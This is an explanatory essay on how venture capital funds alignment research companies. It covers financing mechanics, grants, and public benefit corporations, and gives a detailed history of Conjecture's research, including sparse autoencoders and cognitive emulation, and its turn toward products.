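# Venture-funded alignment research companies: what Conjecture, Elicit, Goodfire and smaller firms show about paying for research with equity

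## How venture capital pays for research

Venture-funded alignment research companies sell shares to investors to fund research into making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Several have opened since 2021. The best known are Conjecture, which set out to build AI from steps that people can inspect; Elicit, which makes a research assistant and grew out of a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks.

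Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and training can produce a system that does something other than what its makers wanted. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid this and for ways to detect it. Venture investors came late to the field, which AI developers, governments and philanthropists were already funding. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, employ their own alignment researchers and support some outside work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropists in an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £27 million for some 60 alignment projects,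 including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until recently as Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety at $400 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion in 2026, though the bulletin's compiler calls many of its figures best guesses. Those figures cover policy work as well as alignment research.

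Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. They expect the gains from a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures. A donor who makes a grant gets no share of the recipient's ownership or profits.

### From the first round to the exit

A company that wants venture money first agrees a valuation with an investor. Suppose the founders hold two million shares and an investor offers $10 million for a third of the company. The company creates one million new shares and sells them to the investor at $10 each. All three million shares are then worth $30 million on paper, which is the valuation after the round. The $10 million goes to the company, not the founders. Carta's *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* points out that the money raised, the valuation and the share sold depend on one another, so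 any two determine the third.

A third of a company is a lot to sell at once. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) gives medians for software companies that raised money in the six months to July 2026. Rounds are named in order, starting with seed, then Series A, Series B and so on.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
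| Series A | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |
| Series C | nearly $40 million | $391 million | under 10% |
| Series D | $63 million | $789 million | 8% |

In each round the company issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that earlier owners hold. This is called dilution. If a company sold the median share in all five rounds, its founders and staff would be left with roughly half of it, and a seed investor who bought 18% and never bought again would end with about 11%. Dilution does not by itself make earlier owners poorer, since a smaller share of a more valuable company can be worth more, but it does reduce their share of the votes.

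Shares carry votes at stockholder meetings, but investors usually negotiate for more control than those votes provide. The legal scholar Weiss describes the usual pattern in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. The investor who leads a major round takes a seat on the board of directors. Founders control the board at first, then share it evenly with investors, often with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept. Investors may hold the majority at later stages, and well before then they often have vetoes over strategic decisions such as a new financing round.

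Investors also protect themselves against a poor sale. They normally hold preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. Preferred stock carries a liquidation preference, which means that when the company is sold, preferred stockholders get a fixed sum before common stockholders get anything. Weiss notes that this sum is usually the amount originally invested. In the example above, if the company sold for $12 million before any further round, the investor would take $10 million and everyone else would share $2 million. If it sold for $90 million, the investor would instead convert to common stock, giving up the preference, and take a third, or $30 million. The two choices pay the same if the company sells for $30 million. Later investors add their own preferences, so if a company has raised $100 million on these terms and sells for $100 million, its founders and staff get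 nothing, whatever percentage they own.

Investors usually fund a company in stages. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) explains why with an example. A project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average and isn't worth funding. Suppose a preliminary test has a 10% chance of a good result, and a good result raises the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project is worth $890 on average, net of its cost. The test is worth running at any price below $89, provided the investor can stop if the result is bad. A venture round works as such a test. It pays for the company to reach a milestone, such as proof that a technology works or that customers will buy it, and the investors then decide whether to keep funding the company.

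Many companies do not raise another round. Walker (2026), in *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows*, followed 12,249 seed rounds from 2018 to 2025. Of the companies that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had reached Series A two years later, and no group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. Some of the rest may have chosen not to raise again, though Walker doubts that this explains much. A sound company can also run short of money because investors have lost interest in its sector. Kerr and colleagues describe this danger as greatest for experimental technologies that need many rounds of funding.

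The investor gets cash at the exit, when the business is sold to another company or lists its shares on a stock exchange. Weiss cites averages showing that US startups between 2011 and 2023 took five to six years from first venture investment to be acquired, and five to eight years to list.

### How a grant differs

Grants and venture rounds overlap in size. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, gives between $5,000 and $200,000, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists awards from £50,000 to £1 million. These fall well short of a median seed round, but an established nonprofit can raise much more from several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety laboratory, secured that sum in commitments during 2025, which is more than the median Series B. So a laboratory that needs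 tens of millions of dollars does not necessarily have to sell shares, though one that needs hundreds of millions might.

Grants run for shorter and more definite periods. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, a neighbouring field, describes typical support of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with renewal depending on how the project goes. When the period ends, the relationship can end too, and the laboratory owes nothing. The money from a venture round may also last only a year or two, but investors keep their shares, with the attached votes and preferences, until the exit, which has no set date.

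Giving money does not in itself entitle a donor to a board seat or vote, but donors can attach conditions and decline to renew. When a laboratory has one dominant donor, that donor may have as much influence as a company's board. A donor who disagrees with the laboratory in the middle of the work mostly has to wait for the next application, whereas investors with enough control can replace the chief executive or push the company onto a different course. Kerr and colleagues report that investors often do so.

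Grants and venture capital differ most in what a laboratory must show to get more money. The 2025 *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* offered roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas and asked applicants to begin with a 300-word expression of interest. Applicants to such a programme have to persuade a specialist that the research is worth doing, while a company seeking its next round has to persuade investors that its shares will be worth much more later. Good research can help persuade investors if it suggests a product or attracts a buyer, but a result that every developer can copy for free may be excellent alignment research and add nothing to the company's value.

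Grant programs sometimes also connect researchers with investors. The Alignment Project offered its recipients grants, computing power and access to private investors interested in commercial alignment work.

### What a tenfold return requires

The investor who paid $10 million for a third of the company, valuing it at $30 million, wants ten times the $10 million back. If the stake stayed at a third, the company would have to sell for $300 million to return that $100 million. If later rounds halved the stake to a sixth, the company would have to sell for $600 million.

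A third is also a generous stake, since the current median for an early round is 18%. If the same $10 million had bought 18%, and later rounds had halved that to 9%, the company would have to sell for about $1.1 billion to return ten times the investment. Higher entry prices raise the figure further. Walker found that the top 5% of seed rounds in the second quarter of 2026 valued companies at $200.4 million or more, up from $72.2 million a year earlier. Before dilution, an investor who buys at $200 million needs the company to reach $2 billion for a tenfold return, and dilution raises that threshold.

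Venture investors seek ten times their money because so many of their investments fail. Kerr and colleagues looked at US startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, and those few produced about half of the gross returns. Some of the exit values are estimates because many acquisitions go unreported. Investors also can't reliably pick the 6% in advance. At one successful firm whose records the economists obtained, the scores that partners gave companies at the time of investment had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the investments turned out.

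A hypothetical fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail completely, three return exactly what the fund paid, and one returns ten times its money. The fund's $100 million has become $130 million, a return of less than 4% a year over seven years, before fees. To triple its money with the other nine results unchanged, the fund would need $270 million from its one success. If it owned a sixth of that company, the company would have to sell for $1.62 billion. Since nobody knows beforehand which company will succeed, the fund has reason to back only companies that could succeed on that scale.

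To satisfy a venture fund, a laboratory without revenue must eventually become worth hundreds of millions of dollars to someone, either because it sells something or because a larger company wants its technology or its people. A laboratory that covered its costs from modest contracts and published useful work for twenty years would disappoint the fund, even though it would be a success by most scientific standards. Kerr and colleagues note that investors may shut down a company that looks unlikely to produce a high return, even when that is not best for the company.

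*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper in some fields, venture investors shifted money towards ideas whose prospects they could judge quickly and cheaply, and the share going to complex technologies fell. Only some alignment research fits this pattern. A company selling a software tool for inspecting models can find out within months whether anyone will pay for it, but a theory of how to control a much more capable future system may get no decisive test before investors want to sell their shares.

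Biotechnology also needs large sums and long horizons, yet venture capital has funded it heavily. Kerr and colleagues attribute this partly to pharmaceutical companies that buy unfinished projects. A startup can sell a drug candidate after showing that its chance of success has risen from 0.1% to 5%, because a buyer can verify the science and patents stop others from taking it. Venture investors largely withdrew from renewable energy production, which had no comparable market. An alignment laboratory that hopes to fund itself with equity and without ordinary customers would need a similar market, most likely with frontier developers as the buyers. It would also have to keep enough of its findings private or patented to have something to sell.

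### What a public benefit corporation adds

Founders who worry about mission drift, a gradual move from their intended research towards whatever earns revenue, can register their company as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company that sells shares like any other but names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Most US startups incorporate in Delaware, where *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of the Delaware Code, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. It does not specify how much weight each should get. The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require that.

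Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no legal duty to the public that the company promises to serve, and only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. In an unlisted company, those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The investor with a third of the company can sue alone, but a researcher with a tenth of a percent would need colleagues to join in. Even then, the law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and chose something that some person of sound judgment would approve.

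The public benefit corporation form makes the clearest difference when a company is sold. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available. In July 2026 a Delaware court held for the first time in a written decision that directors of public benefit corporations have no such duty. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes the case. MPower Financing, short of cash, had accepted a rescue that let two lenders raise their holding from about 25% to nearly 85% of the common stock, and other stockholders sued over the price. The court dismissed the claim, partly because the stockholders had challenged only the directors' search for a better price, not how they balanced the other interests. It left open whether a future court might examine that balancing more closely. Under the ruling,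 directors of an alignment company with this form may, but need not, choose a buyer who would continue the research over one who offers more.

Weiss doubts that the public benefit corporation form changes much in practice. Directors of ordinary corporations already have wide freedom to put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and stockholders of venture-backed startups seldom sue. The form is also unusual. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations from 2013 to 2019, against some 50,000 venture investments overall. His point about informal control matters more for a laboratory without revenue. Directors who sincerely want to protect a mission may still give way to funders if the company would otherwise fail.

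### Which companies count, and what to ask of them

The group consists of companies whose stated main purpose was alignment research when they raised venture money. It includes companies that later turned to ordinary products, because excluding them would remove the cases in which equity funding may have diverted the research.

Frontier developers are not counted here as alignment companies. Anthropic does a great deal of alignment research and is a public benefit corporation, but it raises money mainly to build powerful models. Its first two large rounds, of $124 million and $580 million, were about 11 and 25 times the medians for such rounds at the time, according to figures Weiss collects. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, also puts safety in its name and mission, but it too raises billions to build a very capable system. The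 distinction is a matter of degree, since alignment companies may also train their own models, but investors in Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are paying mainly for the models.

Four questions apply to each company. The first is what research it produced, in the form of papers, code or methods that others could use. The second is how much of its staff's effort went to products. Few companies publish this, so the answer often has to come from job advertisements, product launches and what founders have said. The third is who controlled the company, through its legal form, board seats, votes and vetoes. The fourth is what happened to the company and its research, including whether the work continued, changed direction, passed to a buyer or stopped.

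## Conjecture's first year: alignment research on venture money, 2021–2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a research collective they had helped start that built large language models and released them for anyone to use. Alfour had led a company of more than 30 people that developed software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. Many of the first employees also came from EleutherAI, and others had been independent researchers.

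### The launch and the money

The founders introduced the company on 8 April 2022 in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*. They had considered several kinds of organisation and chose a for-profit company with products because it would let them increase investment quickly while leaving them free to expand the research. They also argued that a company that appeals to many investors can pick those who support its mission, and can more easily promise researchers several years to develop an idea. Keeping that promise depended on raising more money or earning revenue, since one venture round may last only a year or two.

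Conjecture had not yet chosen a product when it launched. It mentioned access to useful models, interpretability tools and a complete software service as possible products in a footnote to the launch post, and it expected to spend considerable time on research and infrastructure first. It did not intend to advance the most capable models and thought it could make a profit without doing so.

The founders kept complete control of the company. They named seven backers:

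- Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the software platform GitHub
- Daniel Gross, a startup investor
- Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe
- Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos
- Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI
- Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX

All seven are individuals, although the founders called the money venture backing and said there were other investors too.

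Conjecture did not say how much it had raised. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023), a long assessment of the company by two anonymous writers, puts the figure at roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. Conjecture's leaders complained of inaccuracies in the assessment but did not dispute the sum. It lies between the current medians for a seed round and a Series A.

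Much of the money presumably went on staff, since the founders offered pay competitive with the largest technology companies. From LinkedIn profiles, the critics counted four people in late 2021 and at least 22 by June 2023. Most of the newcomers joined in 2022.

### Simulators, polytopes and an incubator

Conjecture's most visible work of 2022 was *Simulators*, a post by two researchers who share the pseudonym janus. *Simulators* proposed that a language model, which learns to predict how a text continues, simulates whatever could have produced the text. Alignment researchers had often pictured advanced AI instead as an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Given the start of an argument between a doctor and a patient, a model can continue both sides without sharing the aims of either. Janus called these simulated characters and processes "simulacra". On this view, researchers should ask which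 simulacra a prompt brings about and how they behave, as well as what goals the model itself might have.

Conjecture's interpretability team studied neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers would like to know what each neuron responds to, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) gives the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dogs' noses and metal poles, so someone who sees it active cannot tell which of the two is in the picture.

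A common remedy is to study directions instead of single neurons. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature such as "dog's nose" may correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a particular combination of neurons. Black and colleagues objected that a direction does not keep its meaning at every distance from the origin. They scaled up the activity that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer, without changing its direction, and the network then classified the picture as a cheetah.

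They proposed dividing the space into regions instead. In the simplest networks, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so each neuron cuts the space in two. Many neurons cut it into a vast number of flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Inside a polytope the same neurons are always on, and the whole network reduces to a single linear function plus a constant. Crossing into the next polytope switches one neuron on or off, so the network usually computes similar functions in neighbouring polytopes. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

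Their experiments gave this idea mixed support. When they grouped nearby points of activity in the image classifier and in the language model GPT-2, most groups had a single meaning, as they had predicted. But so did most of the directions that a standard statistical method picked out, which weakens the case for abandoning directions. After adjusting for distance, they also found more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.

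The worst result came from scaling up the network's activity. The team had expected the network to change its classification where the activity crossed many boundaries, but it often changed where there were few. They wrote that they were not sure the approach was worth its extra complexity.

Conjecture also hosted Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran from August to October 2022 for people who wanted to develop new approaches to alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund funded the programme, so venture money did not pay for all of Conjecture's work. Most of the five participants said its main benefit was immersing them in the field and helping them understand what makes alignment hard. Refine did not produce the radically different research agendas Conjecture had hoped for, and the company decided not to run it again.

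### The eight-month retrospective

The founders publicly reviewed this work on 23 November 2022 in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They had found no new method for making networks easier to interpret. They said the polytope work had negligible practical use because it didn't let researchers do anything new, and that the team had spent too long polishing the paper. *Simulators* had been popular, but it had taken months, and experienced researchers had not found it helpful. The founders were proud of their software for running and studying language models, which they compared to that of large industry laboratories, but they did not count it as progress on alignment.

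Leahy and colleagues also regretted how they had raised money. They had focused on the established funders of alignment research, which took up much of their senior staff's time. For several months they had shaped their research to be easy for those funders to follow, which slowed it down. In hindsight, they would have built products earlier and put more effort into raising money from venture investors. They wrote that alignment funding had been scarce even before "recent events", presumably the collapse of Bankman-Fried's FTX earlier that month.

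In its first year, Conjecture blamed the pursuit of alignment funders, rather than pressure from its investors, for distorting its research. This is weak evidence on whether equity distorts research less than alignment funding does, because the investors had already paid and the company had not yet had to show them a product to raise more.

Leahy and colleagues had set up a product team at Conjecture under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and said it would not take resources from the research. Ben Pace, a commenter who had met the team, doubted that the two would stay separate. He thought a company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that this could end its focus on alignment. He also wrote that the team had turned out far more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected.

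The founders promised that teams would work in short cycles instead of spending months on one project, and that they would publish sooner, even when the results were imperfect. The interpretability team had already adopted the faster pace and, by the founders' account, had learned more in two months than in the previous six. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported the new policy in the comments. He thought the field had many small findings that a researcher could produce in a day and that nobody was writing up.

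### How sparse autoencoders work

In December 2022, a few weeks after the retrospective, Conjecture published the work that other researchers have since cited most prominently. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Millidge and Braun, 2022) described a simple way to find which features a network uses when those features share neurons.

Earlier that year researchers at Anthropic had given evidence that networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which is known as superposition. It works because few features are active at any one time. A sentence about cooking, for example, doesn't activate a feature that detects DNA sequences, so the same neurons can represent both subjects with little interference. This would explain why a single neuron can respond to both noses and poles. Superposition also rules out many of the usual statistical methods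 for finding features, because they can find at most as many directions as there are neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues assumed that a layer's activity is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) gives an imaginary case in which a model writes "prince" because its activity is 2 times a "royal" direction, plus 0.5 times "male", plus 3 times "young". A researcher sees only the totals for many different texts and has to work out the directions from them.

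The same explanation includes a game that shows why this is possible. One player secretly chooses three directions in three-dimensional space, such as the three axes, and gives the other player many points, each combining only two of the directions. The points all lie on three planes, so the other player can find the planes and then the secret directions, which are the lines where the planes meet. The game depends on sparsity, meaning that each point uses only some of the features (here, the directions).

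A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that solves a harder version of this game, with more features than dimensions. Its first part, the encoder, takes the activity of the layer, a list x of h numbers, and turns it into a longer list c of J numbers:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each number in c is the estimated strength of one candidate feature. W is a table of weights and b is a list of offsets, and training adjusts both. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the encoder can treat a feature as absent.

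The second part, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the original activity from c. It uses a table D, which researchers call a dictionary. Each of the table's J columns is a direction in the layer's space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives Dc. After training, the columns of D are the features the autoencoder has found.

Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible over many examples:

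L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_J|)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activity is from the real activity. The sum of strengths penalises active features, and α sets the penalty's weight. Reconstruction error alone would not identify the features, because with more directions than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to rebuild x. The penalty favours rebuilding x from only a few directions. Every column of D must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

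As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. A reader of the report illustrated this with a single feature. Suppose an autoencoder must reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the square of its error plus the size of its output. An output of 2 gives a loss of 2, while an output of 1.5 gives the minimum loss, 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Sharkey and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and generated each point by adding about five of them with random strengths. They made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together, as they would expect in a real network. Then they trained autoencoders on the points alone. For each true direction, they found the dictionary column closest to it in angle and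 measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match. The score was the average over all 512 directions.

The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely. This surprised the team, who had thought an autoencoder might reproduce the data well while learning the wrong features. The settings also did not have to be exact. The method worked for values of α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features, though larger dictionaries needed larger values of α.

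The results were much less clear on a real model. The team trained a language model with 31 million parameters, tiny even then, and applied autoencoders to its layers. They had no true directions to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. One was whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features, because incorrect dictionaries would be unlikely to agree. On the language model, the agreement score never rose above about 0.4. Another was whether a large dictionary had unused entries, which would suggest that it had more room than it needed, but they found none even with 102,400 entries.

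They suggested, very tentatively, that the model might have more than 100,000 features, in which case analysing a large model this way could cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously, and he suspected that the team had not trained those autoencoders for long enough. He also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the penalty by J, which weakened the penalty for larger dictionaries and made good settings harder to find.

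Others soon confirmed the result on artificial data. In June 2023 *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated it and released new code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. It also mentioned replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. By then Sharkey, Millidge and Braun had all left Conjecture.

### The dispute over research quality

The anonymous critique appeared that same month. One of its two writers was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had no technical role. They considered most of Conjecture's public research to be of low quality. In their first version they wrote that all of it together would at best make a workshop paper, which has to meet a much lower standard than a full conference paper, and in a revised version they doubted that it would meet even that standard. They said Conjecture's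 posts left assumptions unclear, stated speculative ideas too confidently and appeared to select favourable evidence. They also thought the company had hired too fast, before finding a line of research worth expanding.

The critics compared Conjecture with Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory that had received similar funding and also hired mostly people new to machine learning research. They argued that Redwood had done more original and rigorous work, citing its paper on how GPT-2 predicts which person's name comes next in a sentence, and causal scrubbing, its method for testing explanations of what a network is doing. If they were right, Redwood's donors had got more alignment research for their money than Conjecture's investors had. But the comparison covers only two laboratories, and the critics also blamed Conjecture's results on its leaders' lack of research experience,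 which is unrelated to how the company raised money.

Some of the criticism fits *Simulators* better than the polytope paper. The critics granted that *Simulators* offered a useful way of thinking, especially for newcomers, but they found little in it that specialists did not already believe and no real evidence for its boldest claims. They also said the polytope paper's hypotheses were unclear, but Black and colleagues had listed three predictions and reported that one held only in part.

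Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They did agree that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in the retrospective.

A commenter with no connection to the company defended its research more firmly than its leaders had. He described Conjecture's approach as a search for rare large successes, in which most projects should be expected to fail. He said that after the polytope paper, the researchers had started a new project about every two weeks, published whatever they had and moved on if it did not look promising. He argued that it was unfair to hold such reports to the standard of a conference paper, which the researchers had never aimed to meet. He estimated that only about eight people had worked on the public research, and he knew several independent researchers who had changed direction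 because of the sparse autoencoder report and another short Conjecture study.

Another commenter, Rohin Shah, replied that anyone can claim to be looking for rare successes, so a funder needs a specific reason to expect one from this team. The critics added that $10 million and about twenty staff were a lot to spend on speculation. They also asked whether the independent researchers who had changed direction had produced anything worth reading.

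Three months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to real language models. Sharkey supervised the project, which first appeared in September 2023 and later passed peer review at a leading machine learning conference. Around the time it first appeared, Anthropic published a much larger study using sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* described sparse autoencoders as the most successful tools of their kind so far and listed the Conjecture report first among its references.

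The critics mentioned sparse autoencoders only in passing. They judged Conjecture mainly by *Simulators*, the polytope paper and its policy on keeping dangerous findings secret, because the company's leaders had been proudest of those outputs in autumn 2022. The retrospective came too early to include the autoencoder report. Both verdicts therefore left out the company's most influential result, and the defence of quick, exploratory work looks stronger now than it did in June 2023.

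However, Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by only a few days to four months. Anthropic's researchers described the early reports as independent work on the same idea, so Anthropic would probably have used sparse autoencoders anyway. Sharkey also warned that the features might be too fine-grained, might not be the ones that matter most to how the network works, and did not by themselves show how they interact.

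*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that autoencoders score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score cannot by itself show that an autoencoder has found what a trained network learned.

The report was useful research, but it added little to the value of Conjecture for its investors. Conjecture kept its code private but published the method in full, and within six months outsiders had reimplemented it and released their version for free. Many of the interpretability team, including the researchers who understood the method best, had left after the company adopted a new research plan. Anthropic and Goodfire could use the idea without paying Conjecture.

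## Conjecture's turn to products and campaigning, 2023–2026

In 2022 Conjecture tried to raise more money from people who already cared about alignment. That August it discussed its plans in a private online channel with the team of the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that Bankman-Fried financed, and about 15 regrantors, people who distribute a budget given to them by a philanthropic fund. Conjecture disclosed these talks in its reply to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. It described them as a deeper audit than almost any other alignment organisation had gone through, and accused the anonymous critics of using confidential material from the talks. The critics answered that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own impressions.

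FTX and its Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. Conjecture lost the fund as a possible donor and Bankman-Fried, one of its named backers, as a sympathetic investor.

According to the critics, Conjecture also tried to raise a Series B from investors connected with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much alignment research. The round largely failed, and the company turned towards ordinary venture capital. The critics did not date the attempt or link it to FTX. They also said that the movement's main funders had mostly turned Conjecture down or given it far less than it first requested, and that its growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it could not raise enough money.

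Conjecture's reply neither confirmed nor denied the failed round. The critics' account fits the founders' November 2022 retrospective, in which they regretted courting alignment funders and wished they had put more effort into venture investors. The founders presented this as a lesson from experience, but if the critics are right, they also had few funding options besides venture investors.

### The plan for cognitive emulation

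Conjecture moved away from interpretability at about the same time. In February 2023 it announced a new main line of research in *Cognitive Emulation*, which aimed to build AI from bounded steps that resemble human reasoning and that people can inspect.

The proposal began with a complaint that training gives neural networks abilities that nobody designed or can explain. Conjecture called such unexplained computation "Magic". Users were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, long after its release. A developer who works this way can't tell in advance when a harmless system will turn into a dangerous one. Conjecture wanted a system that plays chess well for the same reasons a person does, and its proposal had five parts:

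1. Copy the logic of human thought, not the physical brain. The system should follow the steps a person would follow, and either a neural network or ordinary code may carry out each step.
2. Use as little unexplained computation as possible and keep track of where it is. Conjecture's model was the programming language Rust, in which programmers must write the word "unsafe" beside any code that lacks the usual guarantees.
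3. Predict and limit what the system can do. Developers who understand the parts should be able to set bounds on the whole.
4. Stay at roughly human level. Laws and institutions assume human abilities, so they could also govern a system with similar ones. As a test, an organisation should be able to replace its people with these systems and go on behaving much as before.
5. Keep the system easy to redirect. People can work hard at many tasks that others set them, and Conjecture expected to reproduce this ability without most human emotions and desires.

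Under Conjecture's plan, researchers would use such a system to speed up work on aligning more powerful AI. The company did not expect the system to be safe if left alone to pursue humanity's interests, and a malicious or careless user could still do harm with it. Conjecture also accepted that this was a slower way to build capable AI. It compared the choice to that between the chess programs Deep Blue, which needed a lot of specialised human work, and AlphaZero, which was simpler in design and much stronger. It claimed no credit for the underlying ideas and named several people and organisations with similar ones, including Ought, the nonprofit from which Elicit grew.

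Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) described the approach in more practical terms. The company would build a library of small automated procedures, each able to do one human-level task with the help of models trained for that purpose. A person would oversee the system as it built new modules for new tasks. To check suppliers' invoices, for example, a firm could give each one to a large language model and accept its answer. Under cognitive emulation, one module might extract the prices, ordinary code would add them up, and another module would compare the goods with the original order. An employee could read the result of each step and correct any that went wrong.

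Invoices suit this treatment because people can write down how to check them, but they can't do the same for much of what they know how to do. Conjecture acknowledged in February that a lot of human intuition is "Magic", since nobody yet understands how it works. The plan therefore required researchers either to spell out much of the thinking that people do but can't explain, or to leave those steps to neural networks and find another way to limit them.

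### What readers objected to

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because it thought other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Without those details, the proposal was hard to judge. Several readers asked for a concrete research path, and one called the post a list of desirable properties that didn't explain how to achieve them. The anonymous critics thought the project was extremely ambitious and suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers if it couldn't publish them.

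Other readers doubted that anyone would use the result, because customers would choose ordinary language models if systems built this way were weaker. One reader asked whether Conjecture was counting on lawmakers to ban the alternatives. Another thought the company was seven years too late to build a competitive system from scratch.

One commenter lowered his estimate of Conjecture's future value because of the new agenda. He argued that a small laboratory is useful when it makes components that others can add to their own systems, and gave Conjecture's interpretability work as an example. He thought cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture succeeded on an extraordinary scale. Another commenter replied that the field should welcome a project likely to achieve either very little or a great deal, because most researchers avoid such projects.

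The sparse autoencoder report, whose method any laboratory could use, supports the first commenter. But the new agenda had an advantage for a venture investor because businesses might pay for AI whose reasoning they can check.

### The interpretability researchers leave

Janus, the pair who wrote *Simulators*, left Conjecture in late 2022. Many of the interpretability researchers left after the change of agenda, including Sharkey, the lead author of the autoencoder report. The critics recorded when they left but not why. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (Beren, 2026), Beren Millidge, one of Sharkey's co-authors, lists joining Conjecture and helping to start the boom in sparse autoencoders among the achievements of the decade.

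Leahy had come to think that interpretability might not make advanced AI safer and, by default, would probably be dangerous on balance. He made this argument in a talk at MIT in March 2023, which he later described on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. So Conjecture had a scientific reason to leave interpretability as well as a financial reason to look for something it could sell, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

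### What Conjecture built

The fullest public account of the work, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), came almost two years after the proposal. It compared AI development to maintaining a huge program that no one understands. Engineers change something, run many tests and hope that nothing important has broken. With a neural network, they cannot test each part separately. Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to treat AI as software, made of parts that people can read, test and repair.

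Conjecture's plan had five phases, with cognitive emulation last. The first was Tactics, a platform for building and running programs that use language models. A developer could write a single line asking a model for, say, the name of a fluffy mammal, and Tactics would turn it into a service that other programs could call. It also handled databases, logins and other routine tasks. Leahy and Alfour said poor infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had.

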